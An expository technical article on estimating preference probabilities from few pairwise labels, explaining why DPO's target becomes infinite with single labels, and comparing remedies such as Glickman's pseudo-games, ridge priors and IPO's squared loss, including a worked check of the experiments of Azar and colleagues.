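# Estimating human preferences from few comparisons, and the overfitting it causes in language-model fine-tuning

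## From pairwise labels to a trained model

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers first train a network to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and then train it on pairs of responses that someone has compared, to make responses of the preferred kind more likely. Comparisons are popular because they are often easier to collect than answers written by experts, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In the older form of this stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the comparisons to train a separate scoring network and then train the language model to score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, leaves out the scoring network.

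### One prompt, two responses, one choice

For example, an annotator might be shown the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" with two responses. Response y is two plain sentences, and response y′ is a full page on how air molecules scatter short-wavelength light. The annotator reads both and picks y. This adds one row to the dataset, containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

Developers want to know how people in general compare two responses. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define the preference probability p*(y ≻ y′) as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ for the given prompt. The randomness comes from the choice of person, and each person may have a firm opinion. A label is then a single draw that equals 1 with probability p* and 0 otherwise, like one toss of a coin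 with unknown bias.

The label in the example rules out only p* = 0. It favors high values over low ones, though not by much. A label for y has probability 0.9 if 90% of people prefer y and 0.5 if opinion is evenly split, so it is only 1.8 times as likely in the first case.

Labels can go against the majority for two quite different reasons. Suppose that 80% of people prefer the short answer and the other 20% like detail. A label for y′ from one of the 20% is a correct record of a minority opinion, and asking that person to look again would not change it. Now suppose that y′ contains a false statement, that everyone who notices it prefers y, and that one reader in five skims past it. Labels for y′ are then errors, slips that a careful annotator would correct. If annotators slip with probability e, the chance that a label favors y is

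p*(1 − e) + (1 − p*)e.

This comes to 0.8 both when p* = 0.8 with no slips and when p* = 1 with e = 0.2. No number of bare labels on this one pair can separate the two cases. Telling them apart requires more information, such as a second look or a written reason.

To build *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five annotators to rate each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 and briefly justify the rating. They kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those lay more than two points apart. They attributed such a spread to an overly subjective task or to annotators missing something important, so the filter removes both disagreement and error. This is reasonable for training on clear winners, but anyone who wants to estimate p* loses the pairs on which people are most divided.

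When n annotators compare the same pair and k of them pick y, the empirical preference probability p̂ = k/n is the natural estimate of p*. If eight of ten annotators pick y, p̂ is 0.8. With a single label, p̂ can only be 0 or 1, whatever p* is.

### From choices to scores

Training needs a way to turn probabilities into a scale of quality. The usual scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

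logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0. A probability of 0.8 means odds of four to one and a logit of 1.39. A probability of 0.99 gives 4.60, and 0.999 gives 6.91. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) inverts the logit, turning any number back into a probability.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that each response has a score, called its reward r, and that

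p*(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

The difference between two responses' rewards is the logit of the probability that the first is preferred to the second. The preference probabilities depend only on these differences, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

For a single pair, the model assumes almost nothing, since some reward difference fits any p* strictly between 0 and 1. With a third response it becomes restrictive, because the logit for A over C must equal the sum of the logits for A over B and B over C. If the odds are four to one for A over B and four to one for B over C, they must be sixteen to one for A over C, or 94%. Human preferences may not follow this rule. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point to cycles in human preferences and to disagreement among annotators, and such disagreement can produce cycles.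 Suppose three people rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each person is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. Each comparison requires a reward difference of log 2, about 0.69, but the three differences must sum to zero, so no set of rewards fits all three.

Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, that is, they look for the rewards under which the collected labels would have been most probable. Writing y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, they minimize

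loss = −average of log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

over all comparisons in the dataset. In RLHF the rewards come from a reward model, often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added layer that outputs a single number.

For one pair taken alone, let d be the reward difference r(y) − r(y′), and let p̂ be the share of labels that favor y. The loss per label is −p̂ log σ(d) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−d), and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p̂. The slope is zero when σ(d) = p̂, so the best-fitting difference is d = logit(p̂). If eight out of ten labels favor y, this difference is 1.39.

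### From scores to a policy

A language model assigns a probability π(y) to every possible response to a prompt, and in this setting researchers call that distribution a policy. Training it simply to collect as much reward as possible would be risky, since the reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it has seen, and the policy could also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before preference training. They look for the policy that maximizes

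average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty (Azar and colleagues write it as τ).

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Dividing the objective by β and combining the two terms gives the average, under π, of

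log( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ).

The numerator is almost a policy already, except that its values do not sum to one. Let Z be their sum over all responses, and let q(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. The objective divided by β then equals log Z − KL(π ‖ q). Nothing one does to π changes Z, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals q. The best policy is therefore

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

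where ∝ means "proportional to". This is the target policy. Both Rafailov and colleagues and Azar and colleagues give the proof in full, and both treat the result as already well known.

If the two answers about the sky differ in reward by 1.39 and the reference policy gives them equal probability, the target odds of y against y′ at β = 1 are four to one, the same as the odds among people. The target odds rise to sixteen to one at β = 0.5 and about a million to one at β = 0.1. They also depend on the reference policy. If it made the long answer nine times as likely as the short one, the target at β = 1 would still favor the long answer, by nine to four.

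The policy is impractical to compute directly from the formula because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. In RLHF, developers instead use reinforcement learning to move the model toward that policy. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization uses those scores to adjust the model.

### How DPO removes the reward model

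Rafailov and colleagues read the formula in the opposite direction. If every reward function has its best policy, then every policy is the best one for some reward function, and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The awkward term β log Z is the same for all responses to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is β times a quantity that Azar and colleagues call h:

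h(y, y′) = log( π(y)π_ref(y′) / (π(y′)π_ref(y)) ).

This log-ratio gap, h, measures how much training has raised the log-odds of y over y′ relative to the reference policy. The model normally starts as a copy of the reference policy, so h starts at 0. When h is 1.39, the odds of y over y′ are four times what they are under the reference policy.

Putting βh in place of the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

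loss = −average of log σ(β h(y_w, y_l)).

The loss depends only on the probabilities that the language model and the reference policy assign to responses in the dataset, so developers can minimize it like any other classification loss, without a reward model or sampling new text. Each step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to 1 − σ(βh), which shrinks as the gap h widens.

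When only two responses exist, the target follows at once from the one-pair calculation above, with βh standing where d stood:

h = logit(p)/β.

For p = 0.8 and β = 1 this is 1.39. Developers commonly use a weaker penalty. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives β = 0.5, which would put the target at 2.77, and the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives β = 0.1, which would put it at 13.9. A gap of 13.9 multiplies the odds by about a million, but small changes to each token's probability can produce it, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a model writes in). If both responses are 300 tokens long, it is enough to make each token of one about 2% more likely and each token of the other about 2% less likely.

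The p in the formula is p* if one could ask everybody and p̂ if one has only the dataset. At p = 0 or p = 1 the logit has no finite value, and neither does the target. The condition appears, quietly, in a result of Azar and colleagues: they prove that DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy even where preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that some finite set of rewards minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss. (Their own method, identity preference optimization or IPO, has a squared loss with a finite target.)

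### What preference datasets contain

How often p̂ is exactly 0 or 1 depends on how people build the datasets. Almost all open preference datasets consist of pairs rather than longer rankings, according to *Preference Packing* (2026), and most have many prompts with very little data on each. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compares earlier datasets and lists one annotator per prompt for both HH, Anthropic's collection of judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness, and PRISM, which drew on 1,500 annotators. In the public votes that LMArena (2025) released, each row is likewise a single vote. Visitors to its website type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for one, a tie or "both bad". A second vote on the same pair is unlikely because prompts rarely recur from one pair of models to another, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*.

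Some datasets have a few pairs per prompt. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes 5,386 pairs for 2,243 prompts, usually pairing one accepted response with each of two or three rejected ones. The extra pairs compare different responses rather than adding more people's judgments of the same pair.

In much of the data now in use, no person compared the responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a set of 259,922 prompts called Dolci Instruct DPO. For many of the pairs, the developers took the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model; for others, a GPT model judged the responses. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) trains on this set and on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 annotated. For such pairs, p* is hypothetical: it is the share of people who would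 prefer the chosen response if anyone asked them. When the chosen response comes from a large model and the rejected one from a very small model, that share is presumably close to 1, so p̂ = 1 may be a fair estimate of the probability, even though its logit is infinite.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Who or what decides | Human judgments per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | annotators | 1 |
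| PRISM | 27,172 | annotators | 1 |
| LMArena votes | about 140,000 | the user who wrote the prompt | 1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | GPT-4 | 0 |
| Dolci Instruct DPO | 259,922 | model size or a GPT judge | 0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | trained annotators | 3–5 |

The last row is one of a few exceptions. Others include the repeated labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses to compute a preference share for each pair.

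## Five wins in a row: estimating a probability from a few comparisons

Suppose player A plays player B five times and wins every game. Glickman (2026) uses this example in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* to show how maximum likelihood fails on small samples. If A wins each game with probability p, the chance of five straight wins is p⁵, which is largest at p = 1. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore p̂ = 1, which under the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite gap between the two players' scores. Glickman accepts this estimate as a summary of the likelihood but not as a prediction, because B could still win a later game. The same calculation applies when five annotators compare two responses and all pick y.

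### What five wins rule out

A player with a true winning probability of 0.55 wins five games in a row about 5% of the time, so at 95% one-sided confidence, five wins rule out only values of p below 0.55. They are fairly good evidence that A is the better player, since A would win all five games only one time in 32 if the players were evenly matched. They are much weaker evidence of how much better A is, because the score gap could be 0.2 or anything larger. Ten straight wins would raise the lower limit on p to 0.74, and raising it to 0.95 would take 59. No number of straight wins would bring the upper limit below 1.

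The number of labels that favor y follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With p* = 0.8 and five labels, the most likely result is four for y, with a probability of 41%. All five favor y 33% of the time, and three do 20% of the time. The estimate p̂ equals p* on average for any number of labels n, but its standard deviation is √(p*(1 − p*)/n), which is 0.40 for one label and 0.18 for five.

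The table gives the chance of a one-sided result when p* = 0.8.

| Labels on the pair | Chance that every label favors y | Chance that all labels agree, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The chance that n labels all agree is p*ⁿ + (1 − p*)ⁿ, which is 1 for a single label. Over many similar pairs with one label each, the estimates of 0 and 1 would average out to 0.8, but their logits would have no defined average because each is plus or minus infinity.

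One-sided results become rarer with more labels, but only slowly. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) adds up the same two terms over all pairs to bound the chance that at least one pair ends up one-sided. For ten items, all compared with one another and none with more than a 0.8 chance of beating another, the bound falls below 5% only once each pair has been compared 34 times. Scores can still be finite when some pairs are one-sided, because results against other items can also limit them.

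### Ford's condition

L. R. Ford Jr. worked out in 1957 exactly when finite estimates exist. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, state his result in terms of teams. The estimates are all finite if and only if there is no way to divide the teams into two groups so that one group won every game between them or the groups never played each other. An equivalent test is to draw an arrow from winner to loser for every game and check that every team can be reached from every other by following arrows.

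The smallest graph that passes with one game per pair is a loop in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. However the three teams are split into two groups, each group has lost to a team in the other. The best fit gives all three the same score, so each has a 0.5 chance against each of the others. Fitted alone, each pair would have given p̂ = 0 or 1 and an infinite gap. The gaps are finite here because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a team has the same score against every opponent, so A's loss to C is also evidence about A's chances against B.

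Butler and Whelan give a four-team example in which the condition fails. Teams a and b play twice and win one game each, and so do c and d. The only other game is between a and c, and a wins it. Every team has a win and a loss, but neither a nor b has lost to c or d. The fitted probability that either of the first two beats either of the last two is therefore 1, even for b against d, who have never played each other. If d then beats b in one more game, the condition holds, and the fitted probability drops from 1 to 2/3 for a beating c and from 1 to 1/3 for b beating d.

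Nobody can check the condition before the results are in, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. If C had lost to A in the loop, the same three comparisons would have failed. Three evenly matched items, compared once per pair, form a loop only a quarter of the time. In large and well-connected sets of comparisons the condition holds with high probability, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Preference datasets tend to lie at the other extreme. A prompt with two responses and one label is a graph with two items and one arrow, which always fails if each response has its own free score. (A network that shares parameters across responses faces a different condition.)

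One solution is to discard the items that cause the problem. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) dropped three of 66 monkeys from a study of dominance and kept only the largest connected group of teams from a year of international soccer matches. The same rule would discard the whole dataset if each pair had only one label.

Software can also hide the problem. The classic fitting algorithm, which Ernst Zermelo described in 1929, would need infinitely many steps to reach the infinite score of an unbeaten player. Butler and Whelan say that when such a program reaches its step limit, it is usually because some estimates don't exist. The large number it prints depends on when it stopped.

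### Adding games that nobody played

Glickman's remedy is to add a few imaginary results, or pseudo-games. Each player in a pair gets δ extra wins over the other, where δ can be a fraction. If A won k of n real games, the log-likelihood becomes

(k + δ) log p + (n − k + δ) log(1 − p),

and its maximum lies at p = (k + δ)/(n + 2δ). After a single win in a single game, the estimate is

q = (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ),

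and the score gap is log((1 + δ)/δ), which is finite for any δ above zero. One can also start from the desired q and solve for δ = (1 − q)/(2q − 1). Setting δ = 1 gives q = 2/3. To get q = 0.99, Glickman calculates, one needs δ = 1/98.

| δ | One win in one game | Score gap | Five wins in five | Score gap | 80 wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 1 | infinite | 0.800 |
| 1/98 | 0.990 | 4.60 | 0.998 | 6.20 | 0.800 |
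| 1/2 | 0.750 | 1.10 | 0.917 | 2.40 | 0.797 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.69 | 0.857 | 1.79 | 0.794 |

With 100 games the choice of δ hardly matters. With one game it largely determines the estimate, since the gap for δ = 1/98 is more than six times the gap for δ = 1. Preference training then divides the gap by β to get the target. At β = 0.1, one label with δ = 1 gives a target log-ratio gap of 6.9, which multiplies the odds by about a thousand, and δ = 1/98 gives a gap of 46, which is finite but still extreme.

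For a pair with one label, adding pseudo-games changes the target from 1 to the soft label q, as label smoothing does in DPO.

### Penalties, priors and phantom players

The log-likelihood with pseudo-games equals the ordinary log-likelihood plus δ log(p(1 − p)). This extra term is largest at p = 1/2 and falls without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, so it penalizes extreme estimates. For a small score gap d, it is approximately a constant minus δd²/4, which resembles a ridge penalty, where λ times the sum of the squared scores is subtracted. With pseudo-games between all pairs of J items and scores that sum to zero, Glickman finds that the two penalties roughly match at λ = δJ/4.

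The two penalties differ at large gaps, where the pseudo-game penalty grows in proportion to the gap and the ridge penalty grows with its square. After 100 wins in a row, δ = 1 gives a gap of 4.62 and the matching ridge penalty gives 3.91. Both estimates are finite, and we cannot tell from the data alone which is better.

The same term can be read as a Bayesian prior, which states how plausible each value of p was before anyone saw a label. Setting δ = 1 treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and the estimate (k + 1)/(n + 2) is then the average of p after taking the labels into account. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) lists this prior, named after Bayes and Laplace, alongside Jeffreys's prior (δ = 1/2) and Haldane's (δ = 0). Haldane's prior treats all score gaps from minus infinity to plus infinity as equally plausible.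 Newman traces the problem to this prior because it puts nearly all its weight on enormous scores. Maximum likelihood therefore implies an assumption about likely gaps that few people would accept.

A ridge penalty corresponds to a normal prior on each score, centered on zero. Using a logistic prior instead makes little difference in practice, according to *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023). With either prior, the estimate exists even if the results don't meet Ford's condition.

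Glickman's second construction adds imaginary games against a phantom player whose score is always zero. Each real player gets ρ wins and ρ losses against it. Newman does the same with ρ = 1. The phantom connects players who have never met. It also fixes the zero point of the scale, which pseudo-games between real players leave undetermined. If A has beaten B once and ρ = 1, A's estimated chance of winning the next game is 0.74. This is close to the 0.75 from pseudo-games with δ = 1/2, as expected, since both correspond to a ridge penalty of λ = 1/4.

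Whelan argues that adding a third player should not change the prior for the first two, and shows that it does if the pseudo-games are between all pairs but not if they are against a fixed phantom opponent. For example, suppose A has beaten B once, δ = 1, and we add a player C who has played nobody. A's estimated chance of beating B falls from 0.67 to 0.62 with pseudo-games between all pairs, but stays at 0.74 with the phantom. A language model can produce so many different responses that pseudo-games between all of them would shrink the estimated differences to almost nothing, so we would have to limit the pseudo-games to pairs in the dataset.

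Shrinking scores can also help when the ordinary estimates are finite. Glickman fitted scores to the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season, which meet Ford's condition, and chose the amount of shrinkage by how well it predicted games left out of the fit. The best value was ρ = 40, equivalent to adding 80 imaginary games for each team to its roughly 162 real ones. The estimated chance of Milwaukee, the top team, beating Colorado, the bottom team, fell from 0.80 to 0.71.

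### Choosing δ when data are scarce

Choosing δ requires a judgment about data nobody has seen. Glickman suggests estimating the probability q that A will win the next game if A has beaten B once and nothing else is known about either. The value of q then determines δ.

The alternative is cross-validation, the method used for the baseball season. The analyst sets aside part of the data, fits the rest with several values of δ, and keeps the value that best predicts the part set aside. Glickman warns that very small or very one-sided datasets may contain too little information for a stable choice of δ, in which case judgment or a fully specified prior may work better. Standard errors from the final fit also don't include the uncertainty in δ.

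Cross-validation can work badly on the five-game match. It leaves out each game in turn and predicts it from the other four. Since A won all five, the best prediction is certainty, so cross-validation picks δ = 0 and the infinite gap returns. If B had won one of the five games, the same procedure would pick δ = 3 and estimate A's chance of winning at 7/11, or 0.64, well below the observed share of 0.8. With one label on an isolated pair, leaving it out leaves no data, so the prediction is 1/2 for every positive δ and all of them score the same.

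Larger datasets can behave this way too. In *To tune or not to tune*, Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021) simulated 500 medical datasets of 100 patients each, with a rare outcome and one yes-or-no predictor, and tuned a ridge penalty on each by cross-validation. Cross-validation chose the smallest available penalty in 42% of the datasets and the largest in 38%. A penalty fixed in advance, based on a plausible range of effect sizes, gave much steadier results. The simulations used ordinary logistic regression. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of it, and one-sided results cause the same failure in both.

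When many items share opponents, the spread of their results gives some information about how much to shrink the estimates. Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, estimate the ridge penalty from how often an item that wins one comparison also wins another. In their simulated tournaments, this predicted later games about as well as cross-validation did. With 20 items and little training data, maximum likelihood did worse than a forecast that ignored the players' strengths. For sparse data, however, Varin and Firth also add two imaginary results per item when estimating the penalty, so the method still requires a judgment, now about the penalty rather than the strengths themselves.

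For preference labels, q is the chance, under the prior that corresponds to δ, that a second annotator, drawn at random, agrees with the first. If second annotators agreed with the first on 75% of a sample of similar pairs, δ would be 1/2. This agreement can't be measured from a dataset with one label per pair, so a developer who has only that dataset must get q from elsewhere.

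## Two and three responses: the experiments behind IPO

Pseudo-games make the target finite by moving the estimate away from 0 and 1. Azar and colleagues kept p̂ unchanged and instead changed how the training objective uses it. Their main examples have only two, three or four possible responses, so a reader can check most of the results by hand. Two of these results do not follow from the data as printed.

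### A general objective

Azar and colleagues look for the policy that maximizes

average of Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from the policy π, and y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ, which also supplies the responses that annotators compare. Ψ can be any function that never decreases. This is the RLHF problem with a particular reward,

g(y) = average of Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′)) over y′ drawn from μ,

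so it has the same kind of solution, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β).

If Ψ is the logit and the Bradley–Terry model holds, logit(p*(y ≻ y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′), and g(y) is r(y) minus the average reward of responses from μ. That average is the same for every y, so it cancels. This leaves the target policy that RLHF and DPO share, so Azar and colleagues treat both methods as the case Ψ = logit.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" objects that the logit puts a very high value on small gains near certainty. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the logit, about as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91, even though the second change would persuade more than 45 times as many people.

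### One label cancels the penalty

Take two responses, y and y′, with p* = 0.8 and a reference policy that gives each a probability of 0.5. If p* were known, the DPO target would be h = 1.39/β. The policy would then produce y with probability 0.80 at β = 1 and 0.53 at β = 10, so a stronger penalty would keep it closer to the reference policy, as intended.

After a single label for y, p̂ is 1 and the reward difference is infinite, so the target probability of y is 1 at every β. The label has a 20% chance of favoring y′ instead, in which case the target probability of y is 0.

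The penalty fails because it is bounded. A policy that always produces y has a KL divergence of log 2 from the reference policy, so the penalty can never exceed 0.69β, and no finite β can make that outweigh an infinite reward. For a language model, the penalty for always giving response y is −β log π_ref(y), which can be large but is also finite for any response that the reference policy can produce.

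Azar and colleagues say that the penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic. Most of the weakening happens when the preference probability is very close to 1. At β = 10, the target probability of y is 0.61 for a preference probability of 0.99, and it reaches 0.80 only at 0.999999. Few real preferences are that one-sided, but a preference probability estimated from a single label is always 0 or 1, which is even more extreme.

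*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for a wider family of losses. With one label per pair, the policy that minimizes the loss doesn't depend on the reference policy, whatever the penalty strength.

### Deriving a squared loss

The remedy is a Ψ that stays finite at 0 and 1. Azar and colleagues use the identity, Ψ(p) = p, which gives identity preference optimization. The reward g(y) is then p*(y ≻ μ), the chance that a random person prefers y to a response drawn from μ. Since this chance lies between 0 and 1, no target gap h can be larger than 1/β.

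In the example, μ is uniform, so y is compared with itself half the time (which counts as 0.5) and with y′ the other half. The average preference for y is (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65, and the average for y′ is 0.35. The full-information target is the difference between these averages divided by β, so h = 0.3/β.

Developers could estimate p*(y ≻ μ) and use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. To avoid both steps, Azar and colleagues start from the fact that the target policy satisfies

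h(y, y′) = (p*(y ≻ μ) − p*(y′ ≻ μ))/β

for every pair. They prove that it is the only policy that does so, provided that μ covers the same responses as the reference policy. One can therefore find it by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over pairs drawn from μ.

The right-hand side is still unknown. Azar and colleagues replace it with I/β, where I is 1 if the annotator picked y and 0 otherwise, and prove that this changes the loss only by a constant. This is surprising at first, because I/β doesn't average to the right-hand side for a given pair. In the example, I/β averages to 0.8/β for the pair (y, y′), while the right-hand side is 0.3/β.

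The two agree only when averaged over all pairs. Let u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h = u(y) − u(y′). When the square is expanded, the only term that involves both the policy and the labels is the average of h times I. In that term, the labels multiplying u(y) average to p*(y ≻ μ), and those multiplying u(y′) average to 1 − p*(y′ ≻ μ). Because y and y′ are drawn independently from the same distribution, the two parts combine into the average of (2p*(y ≻ μ) − 1)u(y). Expanding the square with the original right-hand side gives the same expression.

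Each comparison then enters the loss twice, once as (y_w, y_l) with I = 1 and once as (y_l, y_w) with I = 0. The first copy is smallest at h(y_w, y_l) = 1/β and the second at h = 0. Their sum is smallest halfway between, and up to a constant the loss is

loss = average of (h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))².

The target for a single label is therefore h = 1/(2β). DPO's loss always falls as h grows, whereas the IPO loss rises once h passes 1/(2β), so training brings h back down if it overshoots.

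This table gives the target probability of y in the example.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, p* = 0.8 known | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| DPO, one label for y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IPO, p* = 0.8 known | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| IPO, one label for y | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

At the same β, IPO moves the policy much less than DPO does, because logit(p) is about four times p − 1/2 near an even split. When p* = 0.8 is known, DPO gives the preferred response a probability of 0.80 at β = 1, while IPO needs β = 0.22 to reach the same probability.

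### What the target keeps from the data

IPO's single-label target is correct on average. With probability 0.8 the label favors y and the target is 0.5/β, and with probability 0.2 it is −0.5/β. The average is

0.8 × 0.5/β − 0.2 × 0.5/β = 0.3/β,

which is exactly the full-information target. The same calculation works for any p* and gives (p* − 1/2)/β. DPO's infinite single-label targets have no such average.

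The single-label target is right on average, but it can be far off for any one pair. Its standard deviation is 0.4/β, which is larger than its mean. At β = 0.1, a label for y gives a target probability of 0.993 and a label for y′ gives 0.007, while the target with p* known is 0.95. IPO still moves in the wrong direction when it gets a minority label, but only by a limited distance. The errors cancel if annotators label the pair many times, or if a network has to give many similar pairs similar gaps, but in those cases DPO's target becomes finite too.

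If k of n labels on the pair favor y, the IPO target is (k/n − 1/2)/β. The target depends only on the share of wins, so it is the same for five wins out of five as for one out of one. Glickman's pseudo-games, by contrast, give a larger gap after five wins than after one.

For a single label, however, the two remedies are equivalent. IPO's target is βh = 0.5, which would be DPO's optimum if the label were 0.62 instead of 1. Setting δ = 1.54 in the pseudo-games method gives the same soft label. In the terms of the previous section, IPO's target is equivalent to assuming that a second annotator would agree with the first 62% of the time.

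### Three responses, one comparison per pair

In their first experiment with sampled labels, Azar and colleagues used three responses, a, b and c, and compared each pair once. Up to renaming, the only possible results are an ordering (a beats b, b beats c, a beats c) or a loop, and they trained on the ordering. The policy was a softmax over three free numbers, one per response, and the reference policy was uniform. They ran the Adam optimizer for 18,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons, using 10 random seeds for each of several values of β.

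DPO put all the probability on *a* at every β tested, while IPO put less on it as β increased. Results varied so little between seeds that the confidence intervals are hard to see in the plots, as expected with only three comparisons to shuffle.

Ford's condition predicts the DPO result, since a has never lost a comparison. The IPO result can also be calculated exactly. The average win rates of a, b and c in the data are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so the log-probabilities of neighboring responses differ by 1/(3β). At β = 1 the probabilities are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, and at β = 0.1 they are 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001. These gaps are the compromise that minimizes the squared loss, since no policy could give all three pairs a gap of 1/(2β). The gap between a and c has to be the sum of the other two.

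DPO and IPO would have agreed on the loop of preferences, because both methods' target policies equal the reference policy at any β. DPO's failure therefore depends on the labels forming an ordering.

Hu and colleagues repeated the set-up but replaced the single labels with known preference probabilities, derived from a Bradley–Terry model in which responses a, b and c have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a strong penalty, DPO now returned to the reference policy, as IPO did. With a very weak penalty (β = 0.00001), both methods put all the probability on a. So DPO does respond to β when it is trained on preference probabilities, and IPO does not stop the policy from collapsing onto one response when β is tiny.

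### A dataset that does not match its result

The next experiment is meant to show the opposite failure, in which DPO drives the probability of a response with no wins to zero. Azar and colleagues give the dataset as two comparisons, {(a, b), (b, a)}, so a and b each beat the other once. They report that the reference policy had no effect on DPO's result at any β, while IPO gradually lowered the probability of the "unobserved" response as β changed.

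Those two comparisons can't produce that result. Both losses depend only on h(a, b), which doesn't involve c, so their slope with respect to c's score is zero and training leaves that score unchanged. The two labels for a and b cancel, so the best gap between them is zero. Starting from a uniform policy, DPO and IPO should both keep each response's probability at about one third, whatever β is.

According to an appendix to the same paper, infinitely many policies minimize the IPO loss if μ never produces the third response, because nothing determines how much probability that response should get.

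A third comparison in which b beats c would produce the pattern Azar and colleagues describe. DPO would give c probability zero at every β, while IPO would give it 0.32 at β = 10, 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.003 at β = 0.1. The pair (a, c) would still be missing, as the text says it is. Perhaps the printed dataset is missing that row, but this is a guess, and their 2023 preprint has the same two comparisons. The general claim doesn't depend on whether a row is missing, because c has no wins in the ordering either, and DPO's optimum there also gives it probability zero.

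### Larger tables

The published version adds runs with more responses. In one, people are indifferent between all 1,000 responses, so p* = 1/2 for every pair, and the correct policy is the uniform reference policy at any β. Azar and colleagues drew 1,000 comparisons at random and trained both methods on them for 60 passes.

Each response appears in two comparisons on average. By chance alone, about 23% of responses win every comparison they appear in and another 23% lose every one. At low β, DPO gave some of the responses that always lost a probability of about e⁻⁵⁷, and raising β made little difference. IPO also did badly at low β, but came close to the uniform policy as β rose.

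The next experiment used 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. Both methods approached the uniform policy as the number of comparisons grew, but IPO needed only a fraction as many as the other method.

These runs show that chance alone can lead DPO to reject a response with near certainty. They are less informative about how good IPO is, because the reference policy was already the right answer, and a method that ignored the labels would have scored perfectly. A fairer test would include some responses that people actually prefer, so that too strong a penalty would also lower the score.

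### Four responses and one extreme preference

Azar and colleagues also compare the methods on a table of known preferences among four responses. Each entry is the probability that people prefer the response in that row to the one in that column. The last column gives each row's average.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
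| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

They report that at β = 0.1 IPO favors y₄, which beats every other response, while DPO favors y₁ because it beats y₂ with probability 0.99. The IPO result follows from the formula, which gives y₄ a probability of 0.78 and y₁ a probability of 0.12.

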